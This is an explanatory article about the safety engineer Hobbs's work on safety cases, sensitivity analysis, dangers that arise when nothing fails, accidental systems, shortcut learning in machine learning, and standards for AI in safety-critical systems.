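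Suppose the school claims that students can refuel safely because an instructor has shown them how. If a student then forgets to connect the earthing cable, which prevents sparks, the incident report is evidence against that claim. The school has to change the training or the procedure and update the safety case to match. Hobbs found this particularly useful for keeping procedures current. In his summary of the work, he did not claim that the school had fewer accidents as a result.

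In *Driving the Development Process from the Safety Case* (2024), Hobbs, Joyce and Diemert argue that engineers often begin the safety case too late, when they are wrapping up the project. If they start early, they can use gaps in the argument to identify safety requirements, shape the architecture and see where testing would be most useful. For instance, if a draft argument for a train needs evidence that the train will stop when a speed sensor fails, the designers can add a second sensor before anyone builds the hardware. The paper describes a project in which starting early saved work.

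The three had seen benefits in the automotive, aerospace, energy, nuclear and rail industries. This experience is useful, although Jeff Joyce and Simon Diemert work for Critical Systems Labs, a Vancouver company that makes Socrates, the safety-case tool Hobbs used in the interview. Joyce and Diemert had also written *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (2023) with Goodenough and Weinstock, the inventors of eliminative argumentation.

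### Finding the weak points

After one safety case had been issued, someone discovered that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration, which cast doubt on every test that had used it. Those tests supported different branches of the argument, and a tree diagram does not show what separate branches have in common. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2026) proposes a way to find such connections before the safety case is issued.

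They start by giving each piece of evidence two numbers: *x*, the confidence that the evidence is correct, and *v*, how strongly it would support the claim if it were. When two pieces of evidence support a claim independently, the confidence in the claim is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *k*)(1 − *x*₁*v*₁)(1 − *x*₂*v*₂)

Here *k* is any confidence in the claim that does not come from the evidence. In their example, engineers have test results and a mathematical proof that an algorithm is correct. They are 90% confident in the test results, but tests cover so few of the possible cases that *v* is only 17%. A valid proof would fully establish the claim (*v* = 100%), but no expert has fully checked this one, so the engineers are 50% confident in it. If *k* is zero, their confidence in the claim is about 58%. Complete certainty about the test results would add less than one percentage point. Raising confidence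 in the proof to 90% would bring the total to about 92%, so the engineers should spend their time on the proof.

A different formula applies when a claim needs all of its supporting claims to be true. Ordinary sensitivity analysis changes one item at a time. Hobbs and colleagues add details to each piece of evidence, such as who wrote it, who approved it and when, and which equipment the testers used. A program can then reduce confidence in all the evidence that shares one of these details and recalculate the result.

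They tried this on an invented safety case for a train control system, with 58 claims, 5 strategies (explanations of how a claim breaks down) and 42 pieces of evidence. The program flagged a fictional reviewer, Jane Green, for approving a 29-page report suspiciously quickly, less than three hours after receiving it. It then searched for her other approvals. She had approved almost all the verification reports, and doubting them reduced confidence in the main claim by 67.68%.

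Three hours for 29 pages is about six minutes a page, so the warning is debatable. The analysis is more useful for showing how much of the argument depended on one person. The figure of 67.68% is also more precise than the estimates behind it justify, a kind of false precision Hobbs had criticised in 2019. He and his co-authors say that the confidence levels are only starting points and that the method relies on the ratios between them. That reduces the problem, but the size of the fall still depends on the numbers the engineers chose.

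Adding the details by hand was tedious. In a real company, the program could take most of them from the document management system, and the paper suggests that a large language model might do the searching. The method still has to be tried on a real safety case, probably a larger one. According to the paper, the method is also easy to cheat. A reviewer who does not intend to read a report can wait a couple of days before approving it.

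## How Hobbs came to write and speak about machine learning

In the 2022 Embedded interview, Hobbs said that most danger arises without any part of a system failing, whereas engineers who calculate failure rates and draw fault trees assume that a failure causes it. He mentioned a study, mainly of medical systems, in which every part had worked as its designers intended in 93% of dangerous situations. His comments on machine learning later in the interview follow from this point.

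Hobbs did not name the study or say what counted as a failure, and the percentage depends on that definition. A designer who forgets about skateboards has failed in the ordinary sense, although no component has. Medical equipment also depends heavily on the people who use it, so the figure may not apply to a train or an undersea valve. But if the figure is roughly right, halving every failure rate in a product would remove only about 3.5% of the dangerous situations.

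### Danger when everything works

Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the study of dangers that arise even when nothing has failed. White had come across the idea only in Hobbs's textbook, so Hobbs was writing about it before 2022. ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard for road vehicles, had come out a month before White and Hobbs spoke.

Hobbs explained SOTIF with an example he made up. A child on a skateboard comes down a hill towards the road as a self-driving car approaches, with another car close behind it. The recognition software correctly identifies the object as a child, with 87% probability, though it could also be a dog or a blowing paper bag. The car correctly measures the object's speed as 15 km/h. The decision software rules out a child because its designers assumed that children move that fast only on bicycles, and there is no bicycle. It therefore treats the object as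 probably a paper bag. Braking hard for a paper bag could injure the person in the car behind, so the self-driving car drives on.

QNX's *Ten Principles for Building Safe Embedded Software Systems* has another version, in which the child travels at 22 km/h and the car mistakes her for a dog. In both versions, the recognition software, the part most likely to use machine learning, gets the right answer. The mistake is in a human-written rule about children's speed.

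That rule treats something unlikely as impossible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the speed makes a child 20 times less likely relative to the alternatives. The odds of a child fall from 87:13 to about 1:3, which is still a 25% chance. If hitting a child is a hundred times worse than the injury braking would cause, the car should brake whenever the chance of a child is above 1%.

White suggested that the car could brake for anything it was unsure about. According to Hobbs, developers had tried this on the self-driving Uber car that hit a woman in the United States as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The car stopped about once every ten minutes, so the developers gave it a list of things to stop for. The list included a woman riding a bicycle but not a woman pushing one.

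Hobbs took another example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. The US military was moving a live missile between two bases under an aircraft's wing. To make use of the flight, it added a dummy missile for the pilot to fire at another American aircraft for practice. The pilot correctly gave the command to fire the dummy, but the control software could switch to whichever missile had the better shot. Because an antenna was in the dummy's way, the software launched the live missile. It destroyed the target aircraft, whose pilot got out.

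A less dramatic version of the problem occurs in hospitals. Hobbs said that about half of the keypads on medical devices are arranged like a telephone's, with 1 at the top left, and the rest like a calculator's, with 7 at the top left. A nurse may use 20 of these devices in a day, and could enter the wrong dose even though the keypad works correctly.

### Accidental systems

A more imaginative designer might have thought of the skateboard, but Hobbs's next example was harder to foresee because the necessary information was split between companies. In a trial that he dated to 2010, researchers sailed a large ship into an area of the North Sea where they were jamming GPS, to see what would happen to its navigation. They expected the position on the screen to jump about, and it did, from Ireland to Norway and elsewhere, but the radar also failed, which they had not expected.

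The manufacturer told them that the radar did not use GPS, but one of the radar's components, made by a supplier, used GPS signals to keep time. The supplier did not know that the component would go into a radar, and the manufacturer did not know that the component needed GPS. Hobbs calls the result an accidental system, meaning one with dependencies that nobody designed or knew about. Nobody would have thought to test the radar without GPS.

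He had recently been in intensive care after breaking his wrist on ice, and had seen there how such systems might arise. He was horrified by the number of Wi-Fi and Bluetooth connections between the devices around him, and did not know whether anyone had designed them to work together.

### What Hobbs said about machine learning

A member of White's audience asked how to make a system acceptably safe when nobody can audit all of it, for example because it uses machine learning. Hobbs replied that the question was "to some extent, impossible to answer".

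He told a story about a car company in southern Germany that had built a test track for its self-driving cars. The cars learned to drive around it perfectly. The company then built a second track elsewhere in Germany, with the same bends but different advertisements beside it, and the cars could not get around it. Investigators found that the cars had learned to steer by the advertisements on the first track, turning one way at an advertisement for Coca-Cola and the other way at a different one.

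Hobbs said he knew the people involved, but he did not name the company, so the story rests on his word. The fault, which researchers call shortcut learning, is well documented. In one well-known case, a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays had partly learned to recognise which hospital had taken them.

The test track also shows how successful tests can mislead. By Hobbs's formula, 53,000 perfect laps would support a claim of less than one failure in 10,000 laps, but that claim would apply only to that track with those advertisements.

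Hobbs then turned to intellectual debt, a term from Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard. People take on intellectual debt when they rely on something that works but don't know how it works. *Intellectual Debt in the Agent Era*, teaching notes from the Cambridge machine learning group ML@CL, applies the term to complex systems as well as machine learning.

Hobbs's example was aspirin, which he said people had taken for a hundred years before anyone understood it. It was probably nearer seventy years, since Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899 and the pharmacologist John Vane explained its main effect in 1971. Until then, doctors could see that aspirin relieved pain but had no good way to predict how it would interact with a new drug. Hobbs thought engineers would have the same trouble when they combined two learned systems.

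Suppose a car has two learned detectors, one using a camera and the other using radar, and each misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are unrelated, both detectors will miss the same pedestrian only once in a million. If both always miss the same pedestrians, the car will still miss one in 1,000 and the second detector adds nothing. Separate tests cannot show which figure is closer to the truth. The engineers have to test the detectors together, and they would need about three million pedestrians without a joint miss to support the figure of one in a million with 95% confidence.

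Hobbs called software testing "digital homeopathy" because it covers so little of what a modern system can do. For self-driving cars, the QNX paper cites an estimate by Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and the main author of UL 4600. Koopman thought developers might need a trillion miles of road testing to encounter enough of the rare hazards, such as a person in a chicken costume standing in the road. A thousand cars driving day and night at 30 miles per hour would take about 3,800 years to cover that distance.

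### Old problems and new ones

Much of this applies to any complex software. The missile and the radar both went wrong without machine learning, and Hobbs was already arguing in 2011 that nobody could exhaustively test ordinary programs that run many tasks at once. Programs written by people can also fail together. In 1986 John Knight and Leveson published an experiment with 27 programs that different people had written to the same specification. Across a million tests, the programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance.

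A learned system differs mainly in that nobody writes the rule that turns out to be wrong. A reviewer of the skateboard software could find the line about children's speed and object to it, but the German company's system had no such line to find, because no engineer had written an instruction to turn at the Coca-Cola advertisement. The lack of written rules also undermines the tables that Hobbs's team produced for its assessors, which traced each safety requirement to particular lines of code. A neural network stores what it has learned in a very large number of numerical weights, and no separate group of them corresponds to "stop for children".

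A neural network is also harder to repair than a conventional program. A programmer can delete the rule about children's speed and check which other parts of the program used it. Developers who retrain a network to correct one mistake may also change its answers to pictures it used to get right.

Learned systems can also be open to a different kind of attack. According to *The Safety-Critical Systems Club Newsletter* (2025), John McDermid, a safety researcher at the University of York, showed at the club's 2025 symposium how people had tried to fool a self-driving system by putting stickers on stop signs. Security holes in ordinary programs, by contrast, usually come from a programming mistake that somebody can find and correct.

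The comparison with aspirin goes a little too far. The German engineers did discover what their cars had learned, and they could have done so earlier by covering the advertisements and checking whether the cars still turned. Such an experiment can reveal a shortcut even if nobody understands the network's weights. But somebody has to suspect the advertisements first, and Hobbs had already said that engineers were not imaginative enough about such things.

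### Safety cases for learned components

Earlier in 2022, in *Could the Introduction of Assured Autonomy Change Accident Outcomes?*, Twomey, Hobbs and colleagues studied accident reports from air traffic control, aviation, roads and shipping. They asked what would have happened if an autonomous function had replaced or helped the human operator, and found areas where it could have changed the outcome. Their summary does not mention machine learning, and an autonomous function does not have to use it. A study of past accidents is likely to favour automation, because accident reports show where people went wrong but not the accidents that automation might have caused.

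McDermid, one of Hobbs's co-authors on that paper, has since given a more optimistic answer to the question from White's audience. *The Safety of Autonomy*, which he wrote with Calinescu and colleagues, argues that engineers can keep existing safety processes for autonomous systems but need additional methods, especially when machine learning handles perception or decisions.

*Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) covers the learned component itself. The York method, AMLAS, starts with what the component must do for the whole system to be safe. Developers then have to justify their training data, model training, tests and finally the installation. Each stage contributes part of the safety case. The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.

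If the developers at the test track had needed to show that their pictures were balanced, they might have noticed that each bend always appeared with the same advertisement. Pictures of the same bends with other advertisements would have made the shortcut useless. Tests on data not used for training, such as laps of another track, would probably have exposed the shortcut before anyone relied on the cars.

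It would have helped much less in the example of the child on the skateboard, because the learned component there works. Engineers have to find that danger by analysing the whole car. The University of York has separate guidance for whole autonomous systems in complex environments. McDermid and Mike Parsons, another of Hobbs's co-authors from 2022, helped write it.

These methods let engineers build a reasoned safety case for a component they do not fully understand. They do not remove the intellectual debt, since a developer can complete every stage and still not know why the network gives a particular answer. Whether that is acceptable depends on what else in the system can prevent harm if the answer is wrong. A warehouse robot can often stop when a simple, separate sensor detects someone nearby, but a car with another car close behind it may be unable to act safely without recognising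 what is in front.

### Standards for AI

An undated QNX page advertising a webinar by Hobbs lists the rise of machine learning among the changes reshaping functional safety, along with autonomous vehicles, connectivity and software whose behaviour is increasingly hard to predict. The page warns of a "potential storm", with nothing in the current standards to guide engineers.

The second part of that warning is now out of date. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers functional safety and AI in general. It sorts AI technologies into three classes. Engineers can develop the first with existing functional safety standards. For the second, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify other methods that cover what the standards miss. For the third, no adequate set of methods is known. ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, deals with AI in road vehicles.

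TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives information but sets no requirements. ISO/IEC TS 22440 covers the same subject as a technical specification, which can set requirements. The SCSC's complex-systems working group had a talk on TS 22440 in May 2026, according to SCSC's *Safer Complex Systems Working Group (SCSWG)*.

The older standards have changed more slowly. Hobbs told White that he expected a new edition of IEC 61508 in 2022, but *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*, a 2025 report from the US National Academies, still cites the 2010 edition. That edition lists AI as a technique for correcting faults and marks it "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. White thought it inconsistent for standards to reject machine learning because nobody can audit it while requiring Markov models, which she considered little better. Some engineers are trying to adapt the older standards,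 and the SCSC's May 2025 newsletter has an article by Padma Iyenghar on using ISO 26262 for systems with machine learning.

### From machine learning to complex systems

After 2022 Hobbs worked on the broader subject of complex systems, in which machine learning is one of several sources of difficulty. *Characteristics of Complex Systems* (Hobbs, 2025) explains how to recognise such systems. Hobbs writes that safety-critical systems are becoming harder to predict and can cause harm subtler than immediate injury. He does not mention machine learning in his summary.

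Hobbs presented the paper's subject to a community that was already discussing AI and complexity, the themes of the SCSC's 2025 symposium. Parsons opened the symposium with the CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty update to security software crashed computers around the world. Another session covered Horizon, the British Post Office accounting system that led to the wrongful conviction of hundreds of people who ran post offices. Neither the outage nor the convictions depended on machine learning. Nobody had treated Horizon as a safety system, and because of cases like this, the SCSC decided to extend its work to any system that could cause harm.

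Hobbs brought the earlier ideas together in his 2025 keynote at ETAPS, "Weathering the Weather". Its summary reuses the image of a gathering storm from the QNX webinar, and replaces the figure of 93% with "almost all dangerous situations". It describes many current systems, especially those that combine computers and people, as accidental, deep in intellectual debt and prone to emergent behaviour, which is behaviour of the whole system that nobody can explain by examining its parts. Machine learning fits this description, although the summary does not mention it.

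According to his speaker note, Hobbs is particularly interested in using formal methods, mathematical techniques for proving that a design behaves correctly, to predict emergent behaviour. These methods require a precise statement of what the system should do. An engineer can precisely specify "stop the train if the two processors disagree", but nobody has a complete mathematical definition of what a child looks like. Formal methods may therefore be more useful for the software around a learned component than for the component itself.

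Hobbs also edits the guidance of the SCSC's complex-systems group. SCSWG's *Guidance on the Through-Life Assurance of Complex Systems v1* (2025) covers how engineers can justify the safe operation of a system when the traditional assumptions no longer hold. It offers tools that can "either replace or augment" the traditional ones, and an appendix lists some shortcomings of the traditional tools. Allowing replacement goes a little further than McDermid and colleagues, who want to add to the existing processes.

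The group then tried the guidance on possible projects. In *Complex Systems Guidance: Learning from Surprises*, Hobbs and Parsons (2025) describe unexpected results that led them to change the guidance. The revised version, SCSWG's *Guidance on the Through-Life Assurance of Engineered Complex Systems (v2.0)* (2026), keeps the same central question. The summaries of the paper and of both versions of the guidance are about complex systems in general and do not single out machine learning. No chapter title in the third edition of Hobbs's textbook singles out machine learning either.

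AI does come up in the group's meetings. In May 2026 its papers included an example of an accident report for AI. In October 2025 they had included one on Delta Connection Flight 4819, the airliner that overturned while landing in Toronto in February 2025. By the end of June 2026, the group was working on a draft of version 2.3.
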